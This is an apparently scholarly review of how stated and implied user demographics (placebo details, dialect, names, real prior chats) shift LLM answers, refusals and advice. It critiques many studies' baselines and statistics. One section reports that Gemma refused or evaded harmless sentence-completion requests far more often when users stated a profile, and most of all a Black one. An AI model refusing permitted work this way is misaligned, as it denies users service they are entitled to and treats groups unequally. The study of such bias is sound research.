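Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, gave four models prompts with culturally relevant cues and with irrelevant ones. GPT-4's answers were fairly stable, but those of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied significantly with both kinds of cue, even on questions that were supposed to have nothing to do with culture. When a cultural cue changes the answers of such a model, the model may be reacting as it would to any added detail.

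Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared the sizes of the two effects. They asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate the offensiveness or politeness of texts on a five-point scale. One kind of prompt told the model that it was a person of a certain gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo gave it a height, a star sign, a house number, something it enjoyed and a favourite colour. These are the average absolute shifts from prompts without such details, in scale points (the placebo averages are calculated from the published figures for each height):

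| Task and model | Stated demographics | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The placebo moved the ratings as much as the demographics did, and slightly more in three of the four rows. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographics have the more systematic effect, because the size of the placebo shift did not depend on the particular height or star sign. Their figures only weakly support this. GPT-4o's shift in offensiveness ranged from 0.20 for a height of 170 cm to 0.28 for 190 cm, a wider range than across the ten age groups (0.16 to 0.22). Signed shifts would be a better test, since a systematic effect should push the ratings in one direction. The team also ran each experiment only once, so the amount of noise in either column is unknown.

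*Principled Personas* (2025) turns the same idea into a standard that details irrelevant to a task should not affect a model's performance. It scores a model by its worst result among a set of irrelevant personas, which reveals harm to one persona that an average would hide. But the worst of many noisy results will look bad even for a model that ignores every persona, so this score also needs a noise floor.

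A baseline prompt can also mention demographic attributes without specifying their values. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, half of the baseline prompts described the model as a person "of any gender, any race, any age", and the other half didn't mention demographics. Both kinds of prompt gave similar results when the team compared the models' ratings with those of human annotators.

This need not hold elsewhere, because leaving an attribute out is not the same as calling it neutral. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) makes this distinction for simulated users. When a prompt changes only a user's attitude to risk, the model may also choose a different colour of phone case for that user. This breaks no instruction, because the prompt never mentioned colour. A prompt stating that the user has no colour preference would give the model an instruction about colour. Similarly,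 "My gender doesn't matter here" makes a request about gender that a bare question does not.

### The identity a model assumes

A model may make default assumptions about its user. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the race of users who had given no cue, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 answered "White" for nearly all of them, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown". The instructions strongly encouraged guessing, which may have led the two smaller models to choose the largest racial group in the United States.

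A model may well assume by default that a user is White, but a prompt with no racial cue can't substitute for one that signals a White user, because the model apparently answers the two differently. In regressions, LLaMA's and OLMo2's answers to prompts with no racial cue differ from their answers to prompts with a White cue by 2.1 to 6.5 percentage points for health and legal advice, and by about $600 to $700 for salary advice. The differences between Black and White cues are at most 1.5 points and $164. The extra text that comes with a cue probably explains most of the gap between prompts with and without one.

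The dialect test uses standard English as both the uncued baseline and the White reference. Tonneau and colleagues defend this choice because LLaMA and OLMo2 infer that unmarked prompts come from White users, and because dialect shifts the inferred race away from White more than any other indirect cue does. Judging by the inference rates, the second reason holds only for LLaMA. GPT-5.2 doesn't infer a White user from unmarked prompts, so its dialect result compares a dialect speaker with someone of unknown race. Still, dialect gives a cleaner measure than any other cue of how much the answers change, because the two versions of the question have the same length and tone.

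Another way to look for a default identity is to ask whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without any demographic instructions came closest to the ratings of White, college-educated annotators. The similarity score was 0.089 higher for White than for Black annotators in models without instruction training, and 0.047 higher in models with it. On the five-point scale, the larger gap equals a one-step change in more than a third of the ratings. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Schäfer and colleagues also found that ratings from GPT-4o and Claude were 0.14 to 0.22 scale points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings, but all the annotators' demographics together explained less than 2% of the variation in distance.

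A model's answers can resemble a group's opinions without the model assuming that the user belongs to that group. White people provided about three quarters of the ratings that Schäfer and colleagues used, so a model that had learned the average American's opinion would give answers close to White people's ratings even if it assumed nothing about the user.

A third method finds the stated identity that changes the answers least and treats it as the closest to the model's default. The shift in Claude's politeness ratings grows from 0.16 for ages 18–24 to 0.26 for ages over 65, which suggests a young default. But without a cue, Claude's politeness ratings were no closer to young annotators' ratings than to old annotators'. Because a model can have a default by one method and none by another, studies that report a default identity should include the method used to find it.

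### Another group as the baseline

Comparing each group with a stated majority largely removes the effects of length, tone and disclosure, but it also removes any other effect the two groups share.

Comparing two profiles only with each other can hide much of the change from the uncued answer, as an example from Occhipinti and colleagues shows. Llama 70B rated an angry comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies, on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive). Its average rating was 0.62 with no profile, 0.36 when told to judge as a man and 0.05 when told to judge as a woman. Human men and women both averaged 0.375. The woman's profile lowers the rating by 0.31 compared with the man's profile, but by 0.57 compared with no profile. The uncued rating is higher than both profiled ratings, so it would be wrong to treat either of them as the model's default.

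The result also depends on which majority group serves as the reference, and papers are not always clear about this. In *The Personalization Trap*, the reference user is a white Christian man aged 34 to 65 in the description of the method, but non-religious and aged 25 to 34 in the caption to the results. Lower scores for Muslim users would show a gap with Christian users under the first description and with non-religious users under the second.

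Using the average over all groups as the baseline avoids treating one group as normal. A group's distance from that average equals its own shift minus the average shift of all the groups, so the uncued answer cancels out here too. This baseline is convenient with many groups, but the distances always add up to zero. If a statement lowers every group's answers by 30 points, every distance is zero. If the researcher adds a group with unusual results, the other groups' distances change even though their answers do not.

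### Which baseline suits which question

For someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot their age, the right baseline is the answer to the same question with no age stated. The model may answer as if for a default user, but that is the answer the person would get by saying nothing. This baseline is less useful to a researcher who wants to know why the answer changed.

| Question | Suitable baseline |
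|---|---|
| Does stating my identity change the answer I would otherwise get? | The bare question, asked many times |
| Is the change larger than chance? | A second batch of answers to the bare question |
| Is it the identity, or would any extra text do the same? | Neutral text of the same length, position and tone |
| Does this user's history matter, or would anyone's? | Another person's conversation |
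| Is it the information, or the fact that the user disclosed something? | The same sentence with an irrelevant or uninformative value |
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | The other group, signalled by the same kind of cue |
| Which of many groups stands out? | The average over all groups |
| Do two cues change the same answers? | The bare question, with a separate batch of answers for each cue |

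## Where indirect cues change answers more

In the large comparisons by Weeber, Tonneau and their colleagues, explicit statements of demographics produced wider gaps between groups than names or real conversations did. Other studies report nearly the reverse, with models describing a group favorably when the prompt names it but unfavorably when the prompt only hints at it. In most of these studies, the model judges a person described in the prompt instead of answering that person, so the results may not carry over to users.

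### Stated race and dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be", with a tweet in the gap, and compared how likely different adjectives were to come next. The tweets were in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or standard English. In one set, each AAVE tweet was paired with its standard English translation, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". None of these prompts mentioned race. In a separate test, the researchers gave the same models prompts that named African Americans.

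An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that the adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The adjectives it linked most strongly to people who tweeted in AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

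Hofmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to training. Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and then train models on human ratings of their answers, but they have no comparable safeguard against prejudice about dialect. GPT-3.5 was trained on human ratings, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. The average favourability of the adjectives most associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. For AAVE speakers, it rose only from −1.1 to −1.0.

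However, the two tests differ in more than the cue. One asks for a generalisation about millions of African Americans, which a cautious model will make flattering or avoid, while the other asks for a guess about one person based on a tweet they wrote. A closer comparison would be to tell the model that the writer of a standard English tweet is Black. The study's best-known results, on court decisions, show that dialect affects the decisions, but the main analysis has no stated-race condition, so it doesn't show whether dialect affects them more than stating race would. The models convicted defendants in 68.7% of cases when their statement was in AAVE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They chose the death penalty for 27.7% of murderers who used AAVE and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

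Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results. Tonneau and colleagues' dialect comparison has no such control. The negative associations have persisted since the models of 2024. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), nine of ten models linked AAVE to more negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate.

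Two studies found more bias when the prompt named the dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) presented ten models with two writers, one of standard German and one of a regional dialect such as Bavarian. The prompt either named each writer's variety of German or showed a passage written in it. The models then matched adjectives to the writers or made decisions about them, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Both cues produced bias against the dialect writer, but the label produced more. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and had three models rate them for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Adding the name of the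 dialect to the prompt increased the bias against AAVE. That prompt still included the text in dialect, so the study measured the effect of adding a label to an indirect cue, whereas Bui and colleagues compared a label with an indirect cue.

Both teams present their result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, but their labels, "AAVE" and "Bavarian", name ways of speaking, whereas "African American" names a race. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting races, and probably much less hard to stop them from insulting dialects. If that explains the different results, a stated cue weakens a stereotype only where training has taught the model to be careful with that particular word. Testing this would require giving the same models a racial label, a dialect label and a dialect text, which none of these studies does.

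### An indirect question with a stated cue

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, also found that GPT-4 did well on standard, direct tests of bias but showed stereotypes on an indirect one. When a question about two people could not be answered from the text, for example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of 16 words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. It put "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony".

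The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for the score:

bias = (share of group A's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit it) − 1.

GPT-4's list scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum. An even split would score 0. When GPT-4 sorted school subjects between "boy" and "girl", five of the seven subjects it assigned to "boy" were sciences and five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

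In the race example, the cue is direct, because the prompt contains the words "black" and "white". Only the task is indirect, since the model sorts words instead of giving its opinion of anyone. The bias was strongest for the word "black", weaker in tests that signalled the group with African or Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. This suggests that indirect cues have smaller effects than direct ones, but the evidence is weak because the tests used different word lists, and because "black" is also a colour with gloomy meanings unrelated to people.

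### Guessing when the text gives no answer

In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), Vedula, Anghan and colleagues compared stated cues with indirect ones. They adapted the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a test that presents short stories about two people and asks questions such as who has trouble remembering things. The ambiguous stories don't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". For example, the stated version describes an old man and a younger one, while the indirect version calls them Person A and Person B and says that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin. The researchers kept only the indirect cues that human annotators reliably connected with the intended group. No cue for race passed this check, so the test covers age, gender, religion, region, caste and wealth.

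With ambiguous stories, the average bias score of the eight open-weight models was 0.05 with stated identities and 0.32 with hints, more than six times as high. The score combines how often a model guesses with how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype:

bias = (1 − *u*) × (2*p* − 1),

where *u* is the share of "unknown" answers and *p* is the share of the other answers that fit the stereotype. Dividing the published averages separates the two parts approximately:

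| Average of eight open-weight models | Stated identity | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Questions on which the model guessed (1 − *u*) | 12% | 73% |
| Guesses that fit the stereotype (*p*) | about 71% | about 72% |

The hints led to six times as many stereotyped answers, almost entirely because the models guessed six times as often. When they guessed, they followed the stereotype at about the same rate with either cue.

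The two large comparisons of advice to users mostly forced the models to give an answer. If stating an identity mainly makes a model decline to guess, a test that forces an answer will not show that effect.

The form of the prompts may also explain part of the difference in caution. The stated version weaves the identities into the story, while the indirect version puts them in separate sentences at the start, where "Person A has wrinkles" reads like a puzzle clue. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the hints with irrelevant facts, such as Person A having a blue pen, the open-weight models gave the right answer at least 93% of the time. This rules out the extra sentences alone as the cause, but a blue pen doesn't suggest anything about a person's memory. "Person A is old", in the same position, would have been a better control. The original BBQ stories have also been public since 2022, so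 some models may have learned to recognise them.

The three closed models behaved differently. The bias score rose from 0.03 to 0.10 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For GPT-5-mini it fell from 0.10 to zero, although the model guessed on 58% of the ambiguous questions with hints. That zero is the average of a strong lean towards stereotypes about regions (0.36) and leans against those about religion, gender and wealth. The closed models answered only 600 questions each, so the breakdown by group is rough. When the story contained the answer, bias was close to zero on average for all 11 models with either cue.

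### From people in the prompt to the person typing

In all these studies, the model judges someone else, either the writer of a tweet, a job candidate or Person A. Any detail about that person is potential evidence, and a model with nothing else to go on will use a dialect or a wrinkle. When a user asks about blurred vision, the model has a symptom to work from, and the dialect of the question is incidental. Many of the tests also put two people side by side. Kondapally and colleagues found much more bias against AAVE when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. Users in a chat usually aren't being compared with anyone, so these comparisons probably exaggerate the stereotyping that users meet. The same tests also miss some of what can happen to users, because a model can't refuse, greet or patronise a person who is only a character in the question.

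In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) compared stating a person's race and gender with implying them through a name. They gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 descriptions of people in 70 situations, such as applying for a loan or a visa, and asked whether to decide in the person's favour. One version stated the person's race, gender and age. It covered every combination of five races, three genders and nine ages, for a total of 9,450 questions. The other version stated the age but replaced race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington.

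For race and non-binary gender, stating the demographic had a larger effect than implying it with a name. When demographics were stated, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white over white men. This preference was much smaller with names, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers measured every effect against a 60-year-old white man, so these results are differences between groups, not changes from saying nothing.

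The effects also differed in direction. Claude 2.0 favoured Black applicants when the prompt stated their race and showed no clear preference when it gave a name, while the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested were harsher on people who wrote in AAVE. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training against racism may have gone too far and made Claude favour the groups it was meant to protect. Such training would have the most influence when the prompt states a person's race. The models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but dialect may not act simply as a weaker signal of race.

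When Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in the first person, the pattern stayed largely the same. This is some evidence that results for people described in the third person extend to people who write about themselves. But the questions were still about whether someone should get a loan or a visa, so each answer was a judgement of the person asking.

### Refusals with a stated profile and with dialect

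*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how a stated profile and a user's dialect affect the answers of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models responded in one short sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some prompts began with a profile of the form "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." Others gave the instruction, but not the Wikipedia text, in AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control prompts gave the instruction in standard English with no profile.

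Qwen never refused. Gemma sometimes did, and the appendix gives the counts for 2,201 prompts in each condition. "Refusals" here include every reply that fails to complete the sentence:

| Start of the prompt | Refusals | Share | Of these, policy blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction (control) | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Instruction in AAVE | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Instruction in Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
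| Stated profile, White | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Stated profile, Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Stated profile, Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |

The clearest fairness problem is that Gemma gave the Black user worse service than the White user. Their profiles differ by one word and the requests were harmless, yet Gemma refused the Black user 182 more times. The gap is 8.3 percentage points in the raw counts, and Haq and Saldías estimate it at 7.5 points after allowing for differences between prompts.

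Most of the increase from the control has nothing to do with being Black, however. The shift for the Black profile is 537 refusals, which we can split using the White profile:

637 − 100 = (455 − 100) + (637 − 455) = 355 + 182.

About two thirds of the shift also appears when the user is White. The profile adds a race, a gender, an occupation and a request for help, and any of these could contribute. The request for help is probably not enough on its own, since the AAVE and Singlish instructions also contain one. Testing a profile containing only "I'm a sales executive" would show how much of the increase comes from stating anything personal. Studies of the uncued baseline use similar placebos.

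Comparing with the control also changes what the dialect result means. Haq and Saldías report that dialect sharply reduces refusals, but they compare it with the stated profiles and count the plain instruction as the White user's "dialect". Gemma refused the AAVE prompts slightly more often than the control, though the difference could be chance. AAVE users avoided the extra refusals that came with a profile, but so did anyone who wrote in standard English and said nothing about themselves. Only Singlish had clearly fewer refusals than the control. Each condition used a single wording, so the reason might be the dialect or something specific to the Singlish sentence, which tells the model quite directly to write an answer.

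### Did identity words set off a safety filter?

Haq and Saldías attribute the refusals to a safety mechanism that reacts to identity words such as "Black" but not to dialect, though the refusals provide little support for this explanation. Of the 1,743 refusals in the table, only 38 were policy blocks, in which Gemma said it could not or would not help. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The White profile had the most policy blocks, with 15 compared with 7 for the Black profile, but differences between such small numbers may be due to chance.

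Asking for the full prompt is a sensible response to a text that breaks off mid-sentence. One item reads "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", which could easily look as if the user had failed to paste the rest. Haq and Saldías reply that the fragments were the same in every condition, so their incompleteness can't explain the differences. But the opening may change how a model interprets a fragment. The same words look like a sentence-completion exercise after a bare instruction, but more like part of a message after a sales executive has introduced himself and asked for help. Gemma's replies did become chattier with the profiles, and one reply to the Black user ended with "Good luck with your sales work."

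This explanation fits the 355 refusals that the White profile added better than the further 182 under the Black profile, because changing one word shouldn't make a sentence look less finished. The word "Black" made Gemma evade more often, and learned caution about race is a plausible cause. Gemma also refused more on politics and religion than on gender, which is consistent with a safety reaction, though those fragments may also have been harder to complete. Caution about identity would not explain why the Singaporean profile had fewer refusals than the White one. Counting evasions as refusals is a reasonable way to measure service, since the user has to write again either way, but it doesn't show why the model didn't answer.

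The replies that completed the sentence differed much less. A classifier scored how negatively each one portrayed people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with replies to the White user, replies to the Black user were 0.005 less negative with a stated profile and 0.006 more negative with AAVE. In the same comparison, replies to the Singaporean user were 0.008 less negative with a stated profile and 0.016 more negative with Singlish. This pattern is consistent with models using gentler words after an identity label, but few readers would notice such small differences.

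### Which outcomes respond to which cue

| Outcome | Cue with the larger effect | Who is concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or evading | Stated profile, compared with dialect (Haq and Saldías) | The user |
| Answering "unknown" | Stated identity, compared with hints (Vedula and colleagues) | Described people |
| Negative tone | Dialect, by very little (Haq and Saldías) | The user |
| Negative associations | Dialect, compared with a stated race (Hofmann and colleagues); a dialect's name, compared with a text in it (Bui and colleagues) | Described people |
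| Decisions, gap between groups | Stated race, compared with names (Tamkin and colleagues) | Described people |
| Advice, gap between groups | Statements, compared with names and real conversations (Weeber and colleagues) | The user |
| Advice, shift from the uncued baseline | Machine-written conversations and names in the user's message (Weeber and colleagues) | The user |

Indirect cues most clearly exceed stated demographics in evoking negative associations, but that evidence concerns people described to the chatbot rather than its users. For users, indirect cues shift answers more than stated demographics do, though much of the difference may come from the added text. Dialect is the indirect cue most likely to affect users by signaling their identity, since Tonneau and colleagues also found that it often produced racial gaps in advice where names did not.

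Refusals and "unknown" answers both suggest that some models are less likely to give a substantive answer when the user states an identity, though the effect varies greatly between models. Qwen never refused, and ChatGPT 5.3 answered every mental health question Callihoo and colleagues asked, whatever orientation the user stated.

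## Real conversations as the signal

Many people ask a chatbot for advice partway through a conversation about something else. To imitate this, researchers take a real person's chat with a chatbot, add an advice question at the end, and compare the answers by the age, gender and ethnicity people reported in a survey. Because the chats are real, researchers don't have to decide how a woman or a 60-year-old would write. But chats by different people also differ in subject, length and tone, which can affect the answers too.

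The two large comparisons of cues included some real chats. Studies that use only real chats as the cue include thousands of them, enough to investigate which features of a chat change the advice.

### The same questions after 8,011 chats

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) set the pattern for this design in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They also wrote the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark, from which both large comparisons took questions. They put each of the 8,011 PRISM chats before each of 534 questions, giving about 4.3 million prompts each for Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medicine (102), law (100), government benefits (100), politically charged facts (132) and salaries (100).

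The researchers chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least sure about. For each symptom, they tried several durations and ways of asking, and kept the combination that left the model most undecided between "yes" and "no". Answers to such questions are the easiest to change, so the results are weak evidence about clear-cut cases.

For yes/no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and to "no" instead of collecting answers, and tested each question for a difference between groups. In some of the five areas, the probabilities differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

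Comparing probabilities reveals small effects that a few sampled answers would miss, but a statistically significant difference may be too small for any user to notice. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 62% after women's chats and 60% after men's. A model that always gives its more likely answer would say "yes" to everyone. One that answers at random in these proportions would say "yes" to 62 of every 100 women and 60 of every 100 men, on average. The count of affected questions doesn't distinguish this gap from one between 90% and 10%.

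The researchers also tested whether the differences favoured one group across all the questions in an area. Most non-White groups were more likely than White users to be told to seek medical care, and received lower salary suggestions. Women and non-binary users were less likely than men to hear that they qualified for a benefit, although gender has no bearing on eligibility. The largest salary gap was just over $400. The yes/no gaps are in log odds, and the charts for gender and ethnicity extend little beyond 0.1 in either direction. For a probability *p*, a log-odds difference of 0.1 amounts to roughly

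0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points at most.

Some results for age reverse when users state it. After real chats, older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor and received lower salary suggestions. When users stated their age in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, the oldest group received more advice to seek care and higher salary suggestions. The models differ, so the cue may not be the only reason for the reversal, but stating one's age doesn't always produce a stronger form of the effect seen after real chats.

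Two features of the study limit its conclusions about groups. The vast majority of Black participants in PRISM are from Africa, and the vast majority of participants from Africa are Black, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans. The tests of overall direction treat the hundred or so answers that follow one chat as independent evidence, the same problem as in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues.

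### Small gaps between groups, large ones between chats

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 without relying on probabilities or counting the same chat repeatedly. They recorded the model's answers, averaged them over 50 questions in each area, and then averaged across each participant's chats so that each person counted once. Besides PRISM, they used 26,521 English chats from the Community Alignment Dataset, by 1,220 people in India and the United States. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

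Of 240 comparisons between demographic groups, 108 were significant. The table gives the size of the significant gaps, measured between the two groups that differed most, and the largest differences between single chats:

| Difference between … | Suggested salary | Yes/no questions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| the two most distinct groups, on average | $360 | 0.75 (legal) to 2.5 (benefits) |
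| the two most distinct groups, at most | $571 | 1.3 (legal) to 4.9 (benefits) |
| two single chats, at most | $20,000 | 50 |

A gap of 4.9 points means that about 2.5 questions out of 50 get a different answer. Even these figures overstate the typical gap, because they leave out nonsignificant comparisons and always compare the highest group with the lowest. In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, the salary gap between age groups reached $7,849 when users stated their age. That is almost 14 times the largest salary gap here, though their experiment used other models.

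Including an earlier conversation also changed the answers much more than its author's demographic group did.

### Can a model tell who wrote the chat?

The gaps could be small because the models don't recognise the groups. In the test by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 guessed six other attributes from the PRISM chats besides ethnicity. It refused 530 of the chats, mostly on controversial subjects. For the rest, these are the percentages it got right:

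| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi predicted gender and English proficiency better than a strategy of always naming the largest group, but did not beat that strategy for any other trait. For education, it did no better than chance. Its predictions leaned heavily towards the largest groups, and it never predicted that anyone was 55 or older.

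A model can do worse than the largest-group strategy and still have learned something about the users. Suppose 73 of 100 users are White. A model that correctly identifies 15 of the other 27 but misclassifies 20 White users gets 68 right, five fewer than if it had answered "White" every time, but its guesses carry information about the users' race. Kimi might also have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

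A test with two groups of equal size avoids this problem, because naming the same group every time is right only half the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran such tests on Llama and Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from a model's internal activations. They tested the probes on people whose chats were not used in training. The best scores were around 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, even though some of the tests compared extremes such as users aged 18 to 24 with users over 55. When the probes were tested on all the groups at once, the best scores were around 0.4. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, as it was for Kimi. Linear probes can therefore find some information about users in the activations, but not much.

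### What the chat was about

Demographics explain little of the difference in advice between chats, which can reach $20,000. To find what else might explain it, Neplenbroek and colleagues used a regression to predict the advice from the user's demographics and many features of the chat, including its topic, emotional tone, politeness, readability and length. They used ElasticNet, a form of regression that shrinks the estimated effects so that many overlapping features don't produce misleading estimates. Topic was the strongest predictor in most combinations of model and advice area.

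Llama's salary advice after chats from the Community Alignment Dataset is the clearest case. For the same job and qualifications, Llama tends to suggest asking for a higher salary after a chat about planning a luxury trip, and a lower one after a chat about looking for work or budget travel. The model may be using the earlier chat to infer what the user earns or expects, or the talk of luxury may make large numbers more likely. The regression results fit both explanations, but neither requires the model to guess the user's age, gender or race.

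Together, the features account for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary advice in that dataset. The largest effect of a topic, $4,221, is not comparable with the largest effect of a demographic attribute, $85. The paper describes both figures as standardised, meaning that they give the effect of a typical amount of variation in the feature, but the topic figures must be unstandardised. The most common topic covers only 233 of the 26,521 chats, so a standardised effect of $4,221 would mean that even this topic changed the salary by about $45,000, more than twice the largest difference between any two chats.

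A second analysis compares topic and group more directly. The researchers took pairs of PRISM participants and calculated how much Gemma's suggested salary differed within each pair:

| Average difference in salary | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $184 to the difference, and changing the group adds $3 to $14. Yet most of the difference remains when both are the same. We can turn this into rough shares of the variation. If the salaries follow a bell curve, the average difference within a pair is proportional to the standard deviation, so the share that topic accounts for is about

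1 − (1,494 / 1,678)² ≈ 21%.

The same calculation gives between 0.4% and 2% for the demographic group. Topic matters far more than the group, but most of the variation in Gemma's salary advice on PRISM comes from neither. PRISM's topics are 22 broad clusters, plus a leftover cluster for the 30% of chats that fit none. Two chats in the same cluster can have little in common. In the Community Alignment Dataset, a topic is a specific opening question, which captures much more of what a chat is about.

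Chats about the plot of *1984* or *The Handmaid's Tale* also led to more liberal answers on political questions, which is easy to understand. Chats about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor, for no obvious reason. After chats about abortion, Gemma's legal advice was more favourable to the user and Qwen's was less so.

### How a topic can stand in for a group

A topic can create a gap between groups even if the model has no idea who is asking, because groups differ in what they talk about. In PRISM, younger users discussed job searches more often than older ones, and women and non-binary users more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity. If topics were the only cause, the gap between groups A and B would be

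gap = Σ (share of A's chats on the topic − share of B's chats on the topic) × effect of the topic,

summed over all topics. Suppose that a chat about job searches lowers the suggested salary by $2,000, and that 15% of younger users' chats and 5% of older users' chats are about job searches. Younger users will then be offered 0.10 × $2,000 = $200 less on average. The formula also explains how single chats can change the advice a great deal while group gaps stay small, since most topics are about equally common in every group.

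This affects different people than a reaction to age would. A 60-year-old who has been looking for work gets the lower figure, but so does a young user who has been doing the same, while a user of either age who has been chatting about recipes does not. Telling the model to disregard the user's characteristics may therefore do little good. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to give advice free of bias towards any group. The number of significant gaps fell from 13 to 1 for political questions, but stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries.

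Topics might also explain why studies disagree on the direction of a gap. Kearney and colleagues found that models suggested lower salaries to older users, while the 2026 study found slightly lower suggestions for younger users, even though both used the PRISM chats. If models react differently to the same topics, as Gemma and Qwen do to abortion, the same chats can lead one model to favour older users and another to favour younger ones.

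It is less certain how much of the group gaps comes from topics. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran their regressions with and without topic, and including it reduced the estimated influence of demographics by only 14% on average. The published reductions average about 7% for PRISM, where users chose what to say, and more than 20% for the Community Alignment Dataset. This is surprising, because three quarters of the chats in that dataset began with a question supplied by the organisers, which leaves less room for groups to differ in topic. Some of those questions may have been meant for one country, such as one about cafés in Pondicherry, and ElasticNet can also shrink some effects simply because the regression includes more features. Topic is a plausible cause of some group gaps, but these figures don't show that it causes most of them. The broad clusters in PRISM may have hidden part of topic's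 role.

### Conversations written to order

Models seem much better at recognising users' demographics in conversations that researchers write for the purpose. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or teasing friends, and in six consecutive rounds mentions something stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. In the control conversations, the user mentions neutral things such as bread or water.

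The researchers trained probes to read the user's identity from the activations of three models, and tested them at several points in each conversation. In Gemma 2 9B, the race probe classified the user as Asian after 98.8% of the conversations with Asian stereotypes and 7.4% of those without. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the user directly asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed more. After a conversation with Asian stereotypes, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

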